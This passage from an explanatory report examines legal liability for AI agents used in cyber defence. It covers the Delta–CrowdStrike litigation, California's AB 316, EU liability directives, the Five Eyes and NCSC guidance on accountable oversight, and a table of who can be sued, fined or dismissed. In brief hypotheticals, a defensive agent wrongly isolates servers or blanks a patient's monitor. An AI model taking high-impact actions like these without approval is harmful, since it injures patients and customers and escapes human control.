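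Delta Air Lines is testing in court how far such a cap protects a security vendor. It cancelled about 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 and sued for at least $500 million. CrowdStrike says the contract limits its liability to a few million dollars. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta continue with its claims for gross negligence and computer trespass and with part of its fraud claim. The judge found that Delta had alleged enough to proceed but did not decide whether CrowdStrike had done anything wrong.

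Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care, and Georgia law generally doesn't let a company escape liability for it by contract. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. A vendor that released a new model for its agent to every customer at once, without testing it first, could face the same argument.

The trespass claim may matter even more for agents. Delta says it had turned off automatic updates and that CrowdStrike changed its computers anyway. If Delta's theory succeeds, a hospital that excluded its heart monitors from automatic isolation, only for the vendor's next update to remove the exclusion, might have a claim outside the contract as well as one for breach of it.

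The company that built the underlying model is even harder to hold liable, because the customer usually has no contract with it. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds that essential gaps in legal liability for AI agents remain, especially for model developers. For instance, a model update could make a defensive agent mistake migrations for ransomware. The customer could sue the vendor, but the liability cap would limit what it could recover. Proving that the developer was careless would be hard, because the developer may never have known that anyone was using its model to isolate servers.

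Lawmakers have filled some of these gaps. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured party still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Anita Srinivasan (2026) objects that AB 316 assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, and she sees a similar problem in the EU AI Act when an AI agent behaves in ways its designers never considered.

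The EU withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system caused their loss. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. The EU does have a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract. However, it compensates only individuals, for harms such as injury and damage to private property, so a patient injured when a cyber response agent blanked a monitor could claim, but a company that lost a week of orders couldn't.

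Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI largely fits traditional liability law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch would make targeted changes and sees distinctive problems only with complex systems and those that benefit third parties. This is convincing for an ordinary outage, because a company that ignored reports of false isolations was careless in a way courts already understand. It is less convincing when the mistake came from a model that three companies had modified, and defensive agents are often complex systems of this kind.

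The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft and not law, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Much would depend on how "unintended" is interpreted. A model that isolated the wrong server because its customer had left out the migration record might count as acting unintentionally, or as following its instructions correctly with bad information.

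### Official guidance on who should answer

Guidance from government agencies goes further than legislation. The Five Eyes intelligence allies' May guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), puts reversibility ahead of efficiency. It recommends that an organisation's policies define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks, and that the organisation assign responsibility for the agent's errors. It also recommends that people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval, and that the agent take no high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, without approval.

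The guidance doesn't require organisations to name individuals, so an organisation could assign every responsibility to "the security department". It also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a defensive agent that can isolate servers during an attack. The advice isn't binding, but a court or regulator could consult it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A company that gives its agent more freedom than the guidance recommends should record its reasons, and it could reasonably cite the risk of a delay like Capita's 58 hours.

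A post by Britain's NCSC, summarised by DIGIT, says a human must be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access it receives, its safeguards and the consequences. The organisation should settle these roles before connecting the agent to real systems. The post, as reprinted by New Business, also says responsible people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". Incentives matter because an analyst who is reprimanded for every unnecessary halt will soon stop halting the agent.

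Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 asks for "named individuals or groups" to be responsible for an agent's activity in higher-risk uses. Naming a group may bring back the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found among AI agents, so it would be better to name one person with a deputy. In its *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the Government of Canada similarly tells its departments to consider agents only when accountability is "clearly defined and designated".

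### Who can be sued, fined or dismissed

The choice of oversight arrangement affects the company's legal exposure less than its staff might expect. It has more effect on who is likely to lose their job, because an employer can dismiss the person named in a log without proving anything to a regulator. Most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. In the UK, many employees can challenge an unfair dismissal, and an analyst who had three minutes per request would have a good argument. An injured customer could in theory sue the analyst personally, but has more reason to sue the employer, which normally has to pay for its employees' carelessness and has far more money.

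| Arrangement | Who can be sued | Who can be fined | Who can be dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | The company; the vendor, usually up to the contract's cap; directors, mostly by their own company or its shareholders | The company; individual managers under DORA and some national laws | Executives; under NIS2, a chief executive may also face a temporary ban |
| Human-in-the-loop | Also the approver, though few claimants would bother | The company, if slow approvals left people's data exposed | The approver, or the manager who hired too few of them |
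| Human-on-the-loop | Also the person watching, with the same reservation | The company, if nobody could have stopped the agent in time | The person watching, if they ignored a clear warning |
| Human-in-command | Also the commander, if careless in setting the limits | The company, if the limits were plainly inadequate | The commander, or whoever gave them the job without the authority to do it |
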